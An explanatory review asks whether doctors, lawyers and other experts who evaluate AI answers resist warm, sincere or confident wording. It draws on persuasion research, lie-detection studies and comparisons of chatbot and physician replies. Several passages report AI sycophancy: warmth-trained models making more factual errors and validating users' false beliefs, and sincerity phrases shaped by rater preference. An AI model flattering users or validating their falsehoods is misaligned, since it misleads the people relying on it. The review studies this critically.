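# Does domain expertise protect evaluators of AI output from warmth, sincerity and confidence cues?

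## What are warmth and sincerity cues, and what would protection against them mean?

An evaluator of AI output is a person who rates, compares, checks or approves it. Some evaluators are paid per task to read two chatbot answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the answers that people preferred. Others evaluate as part of their profession, such as a doctor approving a drafted reply to a patient, a lawyer reviewing a drafted brief, or a programmer reading generated code before it enters a product. Their task is to judge content, but a friendly or confident manner may raise their opinion of a wrong answer.

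Organisations that have professionals check AI output rely on their expertise. Expertise clearly helps them find errors, but it is less clear whether it stops a warm or sincere tone from swaying them. A cardiologist may reject a warm but mistaken answer about heart failure because she knows the right dose. She may also notice the error and still rate the answer slightly higher than a curt one with the same error. At the edge of her knowledge, she may have to judge the answer mostly by its tone.

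Domain expertise means trained knowledge and practice in the subject of the AI output. An evaluator without training in that subject is a lay rater. Domain expertise differs from knowledge of AI systems and from feeling familiar with a topic. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six factual multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already displayed, three right and three wrong. Where the chatbot was wrong, participants who reported knowing more about chatbots answered more accurately. Participants who called the topic familiar did worse, and they agreed with the chatbot more often. They rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, so the answer may have produced some of that feeling. A study that uses either self-report as a stand-in for domain expertise can get the direction of its effect wrong.

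### One wrong answer in several manners

One of the six questions asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer is Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Yazan and colleagues made the warm version of each answer by having the chatbot rewrite the neutral version with emotional words and emojis. They then added the same complimentary opening and friendly offer to explore the topic further to every rewrite. The wordings in this table are invented. The warm one follows this method, and the other two give the same wrong answer, one in a confident tone and one in a sincere tone.

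| Manner | Wording of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Venezuela has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America, after Brazil. |
| Warm | Amazing question! It's lovely that you care about plants. Venezuela comes second after Brazil, and I'd be happy to look into it further with you! |
| Assured | The answer is Venezuela. There is no doubt about this: Venezuela ranks second, after Brazil. |
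| Sincere | I want to be honest with you, and I may be wrong, but the country in second place after Brazil is Venezuela. |

The compliment and the offer of company are warmth cues, wording that signals care, empathy or friendliness. "There is no doubt about this" is a confidence cue, which signals certainty or authority whether or not the content warrants it. Sincerity cues signal honesty or good intent, and include apologies and admissions of doubt like the one in the last row.

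All four versions name the same wrong country, so an evaluator judging only correctness should mark them all alike. That would be discounting, which means giving a cue no weight when judging something it is irrelevant to. When an evaluator fails to discount a cue, the result is usually called a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality, such as kindness, raises the evaluator's judgment of another, such as accuracy.

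Warmth is the cleanest test case because praise for the question gives an evaluator no information about whether the answer is correct. By contrast, if a system says "I may be wrong" more often when it is more likely to err, a sensible evaluator would mark the answer down a little. Expressions of certainty are also informative if the system's certainty tracks its accuracy. Researchers studying confidence or sincerity cues therefore have to establish whether a cue was informative before they can call it a mistake to heed it.

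The presence of a cue also does not show that it works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a Google model instructed to push one side. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. Manipulative cues differ from friendly ones, but the same caution applies, so measuring the influence of warm phrases requires comparing readers' responses as well as counting the phrases.

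### Ratings, detection and reliance

Studies of evaluators measure three outcomes, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another. A rating is a score for a quality of the answer, such as accuracy, helpfulness or empathy. Detection is whether the evaluator notices an error in the answer. Reliance is what the evaluator does with the answer, such as whether a doctor changes a diagnosis after reading it.

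Whether a higher rating for a warm letter shows bias depends on what is being rated. If a hospital asks for an empathy score, a warm letter should score higher, but its warmth should not affect a score for accuracy. A higher score for overall quality is harder to interpret, because a considerate tone is part of a good letter to a frightened patient. The increase could be a fair reward for tone or a halo effect, where the tone improves the evaluator's opinion of unrelated qualities.

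A cue can also affect one outcome without detectably affecting another in the same experiment. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, warm wording roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = .030), but accuracy on those questions did not differ significantly between the warm and neutral groups (p = .347). The format may partly explain this. Each question had four options, so a participant who switched from another wrong answer to the chatbot's wrong answer increased agreement without lowering accuracy. The estimated effect on accuracy was in the direction of harm, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

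The result for agreement is less firm than it looks from its p-value. Warmth had nearly the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right (p = .057), and the effect across all answers was not statistically significant (p = .077). Most likely, a warm manner made people somewhat more inclined to agree with the chatbot in general, which hurts when the advice is bad and helps when it is good.

To separate good reliance from bad, an experimenter needs to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. Two fractions then do the work:

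- **Relative AI reliance** = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI advice was right and the person adopted it ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases in which the person was right, the AI advice was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a pharmacist answers 100 dosing questions, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. On 20 questions, her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. She switches to the advice on 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. On 30 questions, her first answer was right and the advice was wrong. She keeps her answer on 24 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 0.80. A high self-reliance score alone is weak evidence of good judgment, because someone who ignores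 all advice would score 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance.

Comparing these fractions between experts and lay people can mislead, because a lay person's correct first answer is more often a lucky guess, and people give up guesses easily. Experts may therefore show higher relative self-reliance because they know more, whatever the tone of the advice. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter has to present the same wrong advice in warm and neutral wording and measure how much lower relative self-reliance is with the warm wording. Without that comparison, the study measures something closer to automation bias, the acceptance of a machine's advice without adequate checking, even against available evidence, which can occur with neutral wording too.

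### The tone effect, and why strictness is not protection

To get the corresponding measure for ratings, researchers can write one wrong answer in both warm and neutral wording and have a group rate its accuracy.

A group's **tone effect** is the group's mean rating of the wrong answer in warm wording minus its mean rating of the same answer in neutral wording.

**Protection** = tone effect of lay raters − tone effect of experts.

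Here is a worked example on a scale from 1 to 5. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Neutral wording | Warm wording | Tone effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 | |
| Expert group A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expert group B | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Both expert groups consistently give lower ratings than the lay raters, but only group A has any protection against warmth. Group B rates the wrong answer 1.1 points lower than the lay raters do in either wording, so warmth raises its ratings as much as theirs. Someone who looked only at the warm answers would see experts at 2.7 and lay raters at 3.8, and might conclude that warmth had not influenced the experts.

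Strictness can even make tone matter more. If a company released any answer with an average rating of 2.5 or above, the lay raters would let this wrong answer through in both wordings. Group B would block the neutral version but let the warm one through, so tone would change the outcome only for group B.

A tone effect of zero also needs interpretation. Experts who recognise the error at once may give both wordings of the answer the lowest possible mark, and the formula then gives the full 0.7 of protection. They are protected on this answer because they detected the error. The result doesn't show that they would discount the tone of an answer with a subtler error that they missed. There is some evidence that clinicians resist wrong explanations from AI systems, for example, but that resistance could come entirely from their knowledge of the content. A good experiment therefore includes errors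 that experts sometimes miss.

Measuring protection also takes many ratings, because it is a difference between two differences. If each of the four means rests on *n* separate ratings with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the protection estimate is 2*s*/√*n*. With a standard deviation of one point and 50 ratings behind each mean, the standard error is 0.28, so group A's 0.4 would be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which chance could easily produce. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting it, the experimenter would need about 196 ratings behind each mean, or 392 experts if each rates a single answer. Few studies recruit that many doctors or lawyers, though fewer are needed if each rates many answers. If a small study finds no difference between experts and lay people, the experts may still be protected. A significant tone effect among lay raters and a non-significant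 one among experts is not evidence of protection either, since the effect among experts may be just as large but estimated less precisely.

### How far does tone sway lay people?

Under this formula, expertise can offer little protection if tone hardly affects lay raters. The evidence on whether tone affects them is mixed, and the best experiment on wording alone mostly found no effect.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, AI models' tendency to excessively agree with, flatter or validate their users. In one experiment, 804 American participants each imagined themselves in one of four interpersonal conflicts taken from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault. In all four, the forum had blamed the person whose place the participant took. Each participant then read an AI reply that either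 endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Because the researchers varied content and style separately, they could distinguish their effects.

Content had a large effect. Participants who read an endorsing reply rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were much less willing to apologise or make amends. Style had no significant effect on either judgment, alone or in combination with content. It also did not significantly raise ratings of the reply's quality or trust in the system's competence. Lee told reporters, in an Associated Press story carried by ScienceAlert, that the researchers had kept the content and made the delivery more neutral, "but it made no difference".

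The one exception was that the warm style reduced the boost that endorsing replies generally gave to participants' belief in the system's integrity. The confidence interval runs right up to zero, so this is weak evidence. The null result for style also doesn't rule out a small effect. The estimate for the effect of content on feeling "in the right" has a margin of about 0.3 points either way. If the estimate for style is about as precise, the study could have missed a tone effect of 0.2 points. That would be small next to the effect of content, but not obviously negligible for someone choosing between two similar answers.

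A companion experiment with 801 participants also found that people can rate a reply lower without being less influenced by it. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Those who thought a person had written it rated it higher for quality and trustworthiness, but the endorsement shifted participants' views of the conflict just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

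The evidence on the other side comes from *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered online experiment by Liao and Sundar with 477 adults. Participants followed a conversation with an AI assistant that gave out misinformation, and those who saw a version with many conversational cues reported higher trust than those who saw one with few. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper account of the study, says the assistant was a scripted health adviser called Aida. In the conversational version, it made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The newspaper describes the result as greater confidence in false health advice, while the study's abstract reports only higher trust. Even by the newspaper's account, the conversational style did not lead participants to consider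 Aida more accurate or objective.

According to Liao and Sundar, it raised trust by weakening the stereotype of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgment or feeling. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, they attributed the rise to a different mechanism, the sense of another's social presence. The rise in trust is therefore better established than the reason for it. The experiment also varied whether participants could check the information. Those who checked found it less credible, but according to Век, only 61 of the 122 who had a free choice did so.

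Both findings could be true. Liao and Sundar measured trust while Cheng and colleagues measured judgments about a conflict, but this explains only part of the discrepancy, since Cheng and colleagues also measured trust and found no general effect of style. The difference in treatment seems more important. Participants in the conflict experiment read a single reply in one style or another, whereas Aida's conversational version combined friendly wording with apparent memory and a typing display over a whole conversation. That is a much stronger treatment, and only part of it is tone in the sense of wording. The subject matters as well. People in a conflict care whether the adviser takes their side, and "you did the right thing" is comforting however dry the delivery, so the "neutral" replies kept much of their emotional force. A false statement about health is not comforting in itself, so the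 way it is delivered can make more difference.

On this reading, the two experiments are fairly consistent with the one on factual questions, where wording alone produced a modest and statistically fragile rise in agreement. The difference in warmth was also mild in that experiment. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the supposedly neutral one 4.78, already above the middle of the scale. For lay people, we can reasonably expect tone to have a small effect through wording alone and a larger one when a whole interaction is built to feel human, with the effect varying from one subject to the next. None of the three experiments compared lay people with domain experts, so they supply only the lay half of the formula.

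### When the warmer model is also the less accurate one

In all these experiments, the researchers held the content fixed and changed the manner. Outside the laboratory, content and manner tend to change together. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint of work later published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained each of five language models on 3,667 message pairs from real conversations, with the replies rewritten to sound warmer while conveying the same content. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model factual and medical questions.

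The warm versions made more errors on every set of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical examination questions and 4.9 on general trivia, and averaged 7.43 points overall. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the gap widened to 11 points, and with an expression of emotion added it reached 12.1. The release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) for the *Nature* version gives an example in which the user believes that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model corrects the claim. The warm model invites the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and goes on to lend the story support. (The release also speaks of 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes where the preprint has 10 to 30 percentage *points*, a far larger increase when the starting error rate is low.)

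Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether some other side effect of retraining had caused the errors. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those versions did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models also scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. Telling models to be warm, without retraining them, produced similar but weaker and less consistent losses in accuracy. Warmth itself seems to cause the errors, at least when it is instilled by retraining. The five models date from 2024, however, and developers of newer ones may have found ways to train for both warmth and accuracy.

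This complicates the ideal that evaluators should discount warmth. When an experimenter has rewritten the same answer in two tones, warmth carries no information about accuracy and deserves no weight. When the answers come from two different models, one trained to be warm, the friendlier answer may be somewhat more likely to be wrong, so a little suspicion would be justified. An expert who marks it down might be reacting to its tone, to errors that a lay rater missed, or to both, and we can't tell which from ratings of the two models' answers.

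## Why might expertise protect an evaluator, and why might it not?

Psychologists have long studied when people respond to a human speaker's arguments and when they respond to the speaker instead. Two models have guided most of this research. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who think a lot about the content of a message ("elaboration") take the central route and test its arguments against what they know. People who think little about the content take the peripheral route and rely on simpler cues, such as whether the speaker seems pleasant or well qualified. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes nearly the same distinction, between careful reasoning about all the available information (systematic processing) and reliance on rules of thumb such as "experts know best" (heuristic processing).

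Both models make careful thought depend on motivation and ability. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) counts knowledge and time as parts of ability. In theory, expertise should therefore protect an evaluator, because a specialist can examine the content, while an equally motivated lay rater has to rely mostly on the manner in which it is presented.

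The heuristic-systematic model also gives a reason to doubt that expertise protects an evaluator. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, people prefer to spend as little effort as they can, and they stop thinking once they feel as confident as they want to be. An expert is better able to examine an answer, but she may also feel confident sooner, in which case the model predicts that she will stop sooner. Even when she thinks carefully, the answer's manner can still influence her, because heuristic and systematic processing can happen at the same time, and a rule of thumb can shape a judgment without the person noticing.

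### Likable speakers and informed readers

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested likability directly. In her first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator, who called undergraduates either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature. He then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, which gave them a reason to think it through, while the others expected to discuss a different topic.

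Among the students with no such stake, the likable administrator shifted opinions by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale and the unlikable one by 1.18. Among those who expected a discussion, the shifts were 2.48 and 1.88, which did not differ significantly, while six arguments persuaded them more than two did. Likability made a difference of 1.41 points in the first group and 0.60 in the second, but the test of whether those two effects differed gave p = .25, so the data are compatible with involvement giving substantial protection from likability or none.

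A second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, did find a significant difference between involved and uninvolved readers. Chaiken paired the likable speaker with one argument and the unlikable speaker with five. Students with little at stake were more persuaded by the likable speaker, while those with more at stake leaned slightly toward the unlikable one. Because likability and the number of arguments changed together, we can't tell whether the students with more at stake discounted likability or gave more weight to the arguments.

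The students also rated the speakers, which is closer to what an evaluator of AI output does. In the first experiment, they showed a halo effect, rating the administrator who praised undergraduates higher for expertise, trustworthiness and sincerity, although his opinion of students has no bearing on how much he knows about sleep. In the second, they rated the likable speaker as warmer but less sincere, so warmth and sincerity ratings don't always rise together.

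Chaiken varied how much the topic mattered to people but not how much they knew about it. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, measured knowledge instead. They gave 120 students in Milwaukee two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and two more to list things they had done about it. A week or two later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. His arguments were strong or weak, and each came in a short form or a wordier one with essentially the same information. Like warmth, length is a surface feature that gives little indication of whether an argument is sound.

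Strong arguments changed the most knowledgeable students' opinions more than weak ones did, and length had little effect on them. The least knowledgeable students' opinions moved about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale after a long interview than after a short one. The evidence for a difference between the groups is again weak, because the interaction between knowledge and length was not statistically significant. The measure of knowledge also reflects concern for the environment, and the count of actions predicted opinion change better than the count of facts, so some of the apparent benefit of knowledge may come from caring about the subject.

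The ratings in this experiment give less reason to think that knowledge protects. Students at every level of knowledge judged the strong arguments more valid than the weak ones, so the least knowledgeable could evidently tell them apart, even though their opinions didn't reflect the difference. The longer interviews also made the speaker seem more expert, and knowledge gave no visible protection against this. In Wood and colleagues' averages, length added about two points to the speaker's perceived expertise among the most knowledgeable students and nothing among the least knowledgeable. The groups didn't differ significantly, so this difference may be chance. Still, a reader can apparently keep her opinion steady and yet think better of the speaker because the interview was longer.

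In *Communicator Attributes and Persuasion*, Wood and Kallgren (1988) applied the approach to the speaker's attributes. Later reviews usually cite the study for the finding that likability mattered more to people who knew little about the topic. Of these experiments, it is the closest to the question about warmth, though its participants were not professionals judging work in their own field.

There is more evidence on credibility. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 data sets from experiments that attributed a message to a credible or a non-credible source. Among people with no prior opinion, the credible source was more persuasive by 0.75 standard deviations when they knew little or a moderate amount about the topic, and by 0.46 when they knew a lot. Among people who already had an opinion,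 the advantage was 0.33 with less knowledge and 0.24 with more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Knowledge therefore seems to reduce a credible source's influence without removing it, and mainly when people are forming a new opinion. An evaluator with a settled view of the right treatment resembles the people with prior opinions, whom the source influenced less to begin with. An evaluator who meets an unusual case has to form a view, and her knowledge should help there, but an effect of 0.46 is still substantial. The comparison is rough because Kumkale and colleagues inferred participants' knowledge from each study's topic and description. A source's credibility, unlike a compliment, can also be evidence that its claims are correct.

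The effect of ambiguous content may be the most relevant to evaluating AI output. *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) presented people with strong, weak or ambiguous arguments from a source of high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, credibility alone determined their attitudes. When it seemed important and the arguments were clear, only the arguments mattered. But when the arguments were ambiguous, credibility could bias even careful reasoning. Similarly, an expert may read an answer containing a subtle error attentively, yet its trustworthy tone may lead her to interpret the doubtful sentence in the most favourable way.

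### Sincerity is not a medical fact

A cardiologist learns which dose is right, but her training doesn't teach her to judge whether a writer is sincere. That is a different skill, so the fairest way to test whether anyone acquires it is to study people whose work requires it.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, which means they leaned towards believing what they heard. People with relevant professional experience did no better than others. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, found the same in a separate meta-analysis, where police officers, judges, psychologists and similar professionals averaged about 55.5% and students and other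 citizens about 54.2%.

If questioning suspects for a living does so little to improve people's ability to detect lies, a programmer has no obvious reason to be better at it. Research by Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, and his colleagues offers an explanation. *Sender Demeanor* (2011) showed that some people look honest and others don't, that observers largely agree about who does, and that the impression has little to do with whether the person is lying. Observers did well when the honest-looking people told the truth and the dishonest-looking people lied, but worse than chance when the pairing was reversed. Because demeanor carries almost no information about honesty, experience can't teach people to read it and may only make them more confident in their judgments.

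However, in other experiments, Levine and his colleagues gave observers background knowledge about the situation, and their accuracy improved markedly. The observers could compare a statement with what was likely to be true, and domain expertise equips people to check content in the same way. The lie-detection evidence therefore gives reason to doubt experts when they judge an answer's sincerity, but it leaves open how well they judge its claims.

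### When the speaker is a text-producing machine

Most of these studies used speakers whom observers could see or hear. A chatbot's written answer has no face or voice, so any impression of honesty has to come from its wording. The strain of concealing the truth might in principle show in a liar, but a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose is usually not concealing the right one, and its wrong answer reads as fluently as a correct one.

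Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Looks Like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people produce language with communicative intent, whereas generative models reproduce patterns of language that training has reinforced. Researchers dispute whether language models have anything like beliefs, but an evaluator doesn't have to settle that. The phrase "I want to be honest with you" may appear in an answer because earlier raters preferred answers with such phrases, in which case it is a poor guide to whether the next sentence is true. An evaluator can learn whether a system's admissions of doubt track its errors only by checking many such admissions against the facts.

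Some of these differences favour the evaluator. Text stays on the page, so she can reread it and look things up. A developer can also give a chatbot the same earnest tone in every answer, and someone who has read hundreds of answers may notice this and start to ignore the tone. But people learn this from experience with AI systems, so a lay rater with a year of such work could be better at it than a consultant physician using a chatbot for the first time.

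### Experts' confidence in their own objectivity

Experts may also overrate their protection. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies forensic examiners, calls the belief that expertise makes people impartial the "expert immunity" fallacy. In *Cognitive and Human Factors in Expert Decision Making* (2020), he argues that expertise can make people more open to some biases, because experts work quickly by focusing on selected information and relying on expectations built up over years. Those habits make them skilled, but can also lead them to fill in unclear evidence with what they expect.

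Itiel Dror's best-known study, published with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron in 2006, tested five fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in real casework years earlier, along with the suggestion that the pair came from a notorious misidentification. Four of the five changed their conclusion. The sample was very small, and the study tested misleading information about the case, not tone. It also had no lay group, so it cannot show whether expertise reduced the effect. It does show that irrelevant information can influence experienced examiners on a judgment central to their field.

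Examiners like these may not notice their own bias, because people tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Mental Health Assessment* (Zapf, Kukucka and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,099 professionals who assess people for the courts. More of them acknowledged bias in their peers' judgments than in their own, and most thought they could reduce it by willpower. Any one of them might be less biased than their colleagues, but they can't nearly all be. The survey measured beliefs about bias, not bias itself. Still, an evaluator's assurance that she ignores tone is weak evidence that she does, and if she believes she is immune, she has little reason to ask for a version of the answer without the pleasantries.

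### Does a humanlike manner cause deference?

Lack and colleagues argue that, for AI systems, manner does not persuade people directly, as the discussion so far has assumed. They write about chain of thought, the step-by-step "reasoning" that some models display with an answer, and describe its humanlike form as "a vehicle, not a driver of deference". Seeing a system as a thinker makes it possible for a person to hand a judgment over to it, but people wouldn't ask just any thinker to calculate a dose. They defer when they also believe that the other party knows more than they do.

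On this account, expertise protects evaluators because they compare their own knowledge with the AI's. A specialist has more reason than a lay rater to doubt that a chatbot knows more medicine than she does. Her protection then depends on her opinion of AI as well as her knowledge, and it could disappear if she came to think that AI systems outperform doctors. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which an AI explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Those participants noticed the conflict but doubted themselves because they believed the system was superior.

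The account also implies that different cues should have different effects, although Lack and colleagues do not develop the point. Warmth makes a system seem more like a person, which alone gives nobody a reason to defer to it. Confidence suggests superior knowledge, so it should be more dangerous, especially to evaluators who are unsure of themselves.

This argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it has gaps. It concerns deference, so warmth could still raise ratings through a halo effect. Warmth may also be hard to separate from the belief that the assistant knows more, which is supposed to cause the deference. In Chaiken's first experiment, a likable manner raised the speaker's perceived expertise, so an assistant's warmth might strengthen that belief. Researchers could test the argument by varying both an assistant's warmth and its stated track record. If Lack and colleagues are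 right, warmth should increase deference only when evaluators think the assistant knows more than they do.

### Three predictions

Together, these arguments imply that how much expertise protects an evaluator will depend on the task. The predictions below are about how differently tone affects experts and lay raters, and each could turn out to be wrong.

1. **Expertise helps when knowledge can expose the error.** If an answer recommends a dose that any specialist would recognise as wrong, warm wording should raise lay raters' accuracy scores more than specialists'. The advantage should shrink as the error gets subtler. If specialists were just as susceptible on errors that they had correctly identified, the main argument for protection would fail.

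2. **Expertise helps little when only manner is available.** Asked how honest or trustworthy an assistant seems, or given an answer with nothing to check, experts should respond to warmth and apparent sincerity about as much as lay raters do. (In the "Doctor Fox" experiment, a professional audience praised an actor's engaging lecture that had almost no content.) A clear expert advantage here would suggest that professional training teaches a general wariness of manner, which the lie-detection studies give little reason to expect.

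3. **Expertise fails when motivation or time is missing.** Suppose that specialists reliably catch a set of errors when they can read at leisure. If they have to rate the same answers in a hurry, or believe that nobody will use the ratings, their tone effect should rise towards that of lay raters. It may not rise for glaring errors, which a specialist can recognise at a glance and without the careful reasoning that both persuasion models require.

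## Do clinicians rate warm answers more strictly than lay people do?

In many medical studies of AI answers, raters read a patient's question, a doctor's answer and a chatbot's answer, then score both answers for empathy and quality without knowing who wrote them. When doctors and patients score the same answers, we can see which group the chatbot's manner impresses more. But we can't calculate the effect of tone from these scores, because the two answers differ in content as well as warmth.

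Clinicians don't consistently give chatbots lower empathy scores than patients do, and in one large study they gave far higher ones. There is only indirect evidence on whether warmth also raises the scores they give for accuracy.

### A chatbot against volunteers on Reddit

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer medical questions, and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022. Three health professionals from a team of five compared ChatGPT's answer to each question with the doctor's, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated the quality of information good or very good in 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 22.1% of the doctors'. For empathy, 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers and 4.6% of the doctors' received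 one of the top two grades.

It is hard to tell how much of this preference came from warmth. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. A volunteer who types two sentences leaves out reassurance, but also warning signs, other possible diagnoses and advice on what to do next. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), trained assistants coded the answers to 65 of these questions. The chatbot's answers contained more validation of feelings, more reassurance and more praise for seeking help. They also contained more biomedical information and had a clearer structure, while the doctors' answers seemed much more hurried. Professionals could have preferred the chatbot's answers for any of these reasons.

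The five evaluators, all co-authors of the paper, had no answer key and scored "the quality of information provided" without a separate mark for accuracy. Ayers and colleagues removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but the length and polish of the chatbot's answers may have made many easy to recognise.

One example in the paper suggests that manner affected the evaluators' choices. A runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician replied with only a list of danger signs and an instruction to rush to the emergency room if any appeared. The evaluators rated this answer higher on average than the chatbot's for quality (4.67 against 4.33) but much lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all three preferred the chatbot's. It may be reasonable to prefer the kinder of two sound answers, but training a model on such preferences rewards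 it for the kinder answer even where professionals thought the other more informative.

### The same cancer answers, rated by doctors and patients

Two papers on cancer questions can be compared more closely because they share most of their material. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) took 200 questions from the same Reddit forum and had three chatbots answer them. Six oncology physicians, in two teams of three, scored the chatbots' and doctors' answers from 1 to 5. They rated Claude's answers highest for empathy, at 3.62 compared with 2.43 for the doctors', and rated all three chatbots above the doctors for quality.

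The researchers asked the chatbots to keep to the doctors' average of 125 words. Claude exceeded this by about 70 words, but GPT-4 averaged 140, which was not significantly longer than the doctors' answers. GPT-4 still scored higher than the doctors for quality (3.52 against 3.00) and empathy (3.28 against 2.43), so length cannot explain the whole advantage.

Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, then asked 45 people with cancer to rate the empathy of answers to 100 questions from that collection. The questions and the doctors' answers were the same. The researchers describe Claude's answers as the same too, but report in their methods section that Claude answered under a new 100-word limit. If some of its answers were new, the comparison is less direct for Claude than for the doctors.

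The patients rated empathy more strictly than the physicians did. They gave the doctors' answers an average of 2.01, compared with 2.24 from the physicians, and gave Claude's answers 3.35, compared with 3.51. But strict raters can still be swayed, and Claude's lead over the doctors was nearly the same in both groups, at 1.34 points among patients and 1.27 among physicians. If we treat the four averages as independent, the 0.07 difference between those leads has a margin of error of about 0.24 either way. That margin reflects variation between answers and understates our uncertainty about doctors in general, since only six of them took part.

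The patient sample was also small and unusual. Chen and colleagues had planned 200 participants but stopped at 45 after an interim analysis. Of those 45, 71% were over 65, about three quarters were men and 78% had a university degree. The patients rated only empathy, so we don't know whether Claude's manner also made its medical advice seem sounder to them.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*. They collected 4,257 text consultations from 17 oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the patients' messages. Three oncologists and 20 people with cancer then rated both sets of answers. When the messages asked for an explanation of symptoms or test results, the oncologists rated 76% of the chatbot's answers "great" or "excellent" for empathy, compared with 6% of the doctors'.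 The patient raters gave those grades to 57% of the chatbot's answers and 62% of the doctors'. The two groups disagreed about as much when the messages asked for a decision about treatment. The oncologists again found the chatbot more empathetic, but the patient raters gave the top two grades to only 17% of its answers, compared with 70% of the doctors'.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists took the chatbot's thoroughness for empathy because it added words of comfort and lifestyle advice, while patients struggled to find the important information in its long replies. The study didn't test this explanation, but it fits the idea that clinicians can misjudge how a letter will feel to its recipient. The chatbot was also at a disadvantage because it saw only what patients had written, while the doctors knew many of them and their histories. The patient raters, who hadn't sent the messages,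 may have recognised a doctor's familiarity with a case as a form of care.

### Fifteen studies and two exceptions in dermatology

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies comparing the empathy of chatbots and health professionals. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot had a statistically significant advantage. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data gave an average advantage for chatbots of 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

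In all 15 studies, the raters read exchanges they had not taken part in. Five studies used only health professionals, six combined them with patients or lay people, one used only patients, and three used students, trainees or researchers. Fourteen measured empathy with unvalidated tools, most often a single question scored from 1 to 5. The wording also varied, so a high score did not always mean the same thing. One study asked how "empathetic or friendly" an answer was, while another asked about compassion.

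In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers as more empathetic than those of surgeons and their staff, but ratings of its brief answers did not differ significantly from ratings of the human answers. *Empathy AI in healthcare*, a 2025 study, also lists length as a predictor of ratings for compassion. Shortening an answer removes information along with kind phrases, so neither finding isolates the effect of warmth.

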